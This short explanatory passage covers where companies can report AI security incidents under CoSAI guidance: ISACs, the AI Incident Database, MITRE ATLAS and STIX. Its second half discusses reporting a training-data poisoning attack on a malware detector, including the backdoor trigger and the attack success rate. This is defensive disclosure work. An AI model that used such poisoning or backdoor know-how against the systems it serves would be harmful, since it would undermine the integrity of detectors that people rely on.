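CoSAI lists several places besides the authorities where companies can share information about an AI incident. Companies in the same sector can exchange details privately through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The AI Incident Database accepts public reports, and MITRE ATLAS accepts case studies of attacks on AI systems. CoSAI recommends removing personal data first, but acknowledges that the extra work discourages companies from sharing.

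For technical details, it points to STIX, a standard format that lets security tools exchange threat information automatically. STIX suits file fingerprints and network addresses. But a trigger made of 128 features in one vendor's software would be of little use to a company whose detector uses different features, so the team should send example files as well.

ATLAS is the natural place for a lasting public record. To be more useful than the ATLAS entry on VirusTotal poisoning, a submission should state how many samples were poisoned, how they entered the training data, the attack success rate before and after the repair, and how many past verdicts the team had to correct.
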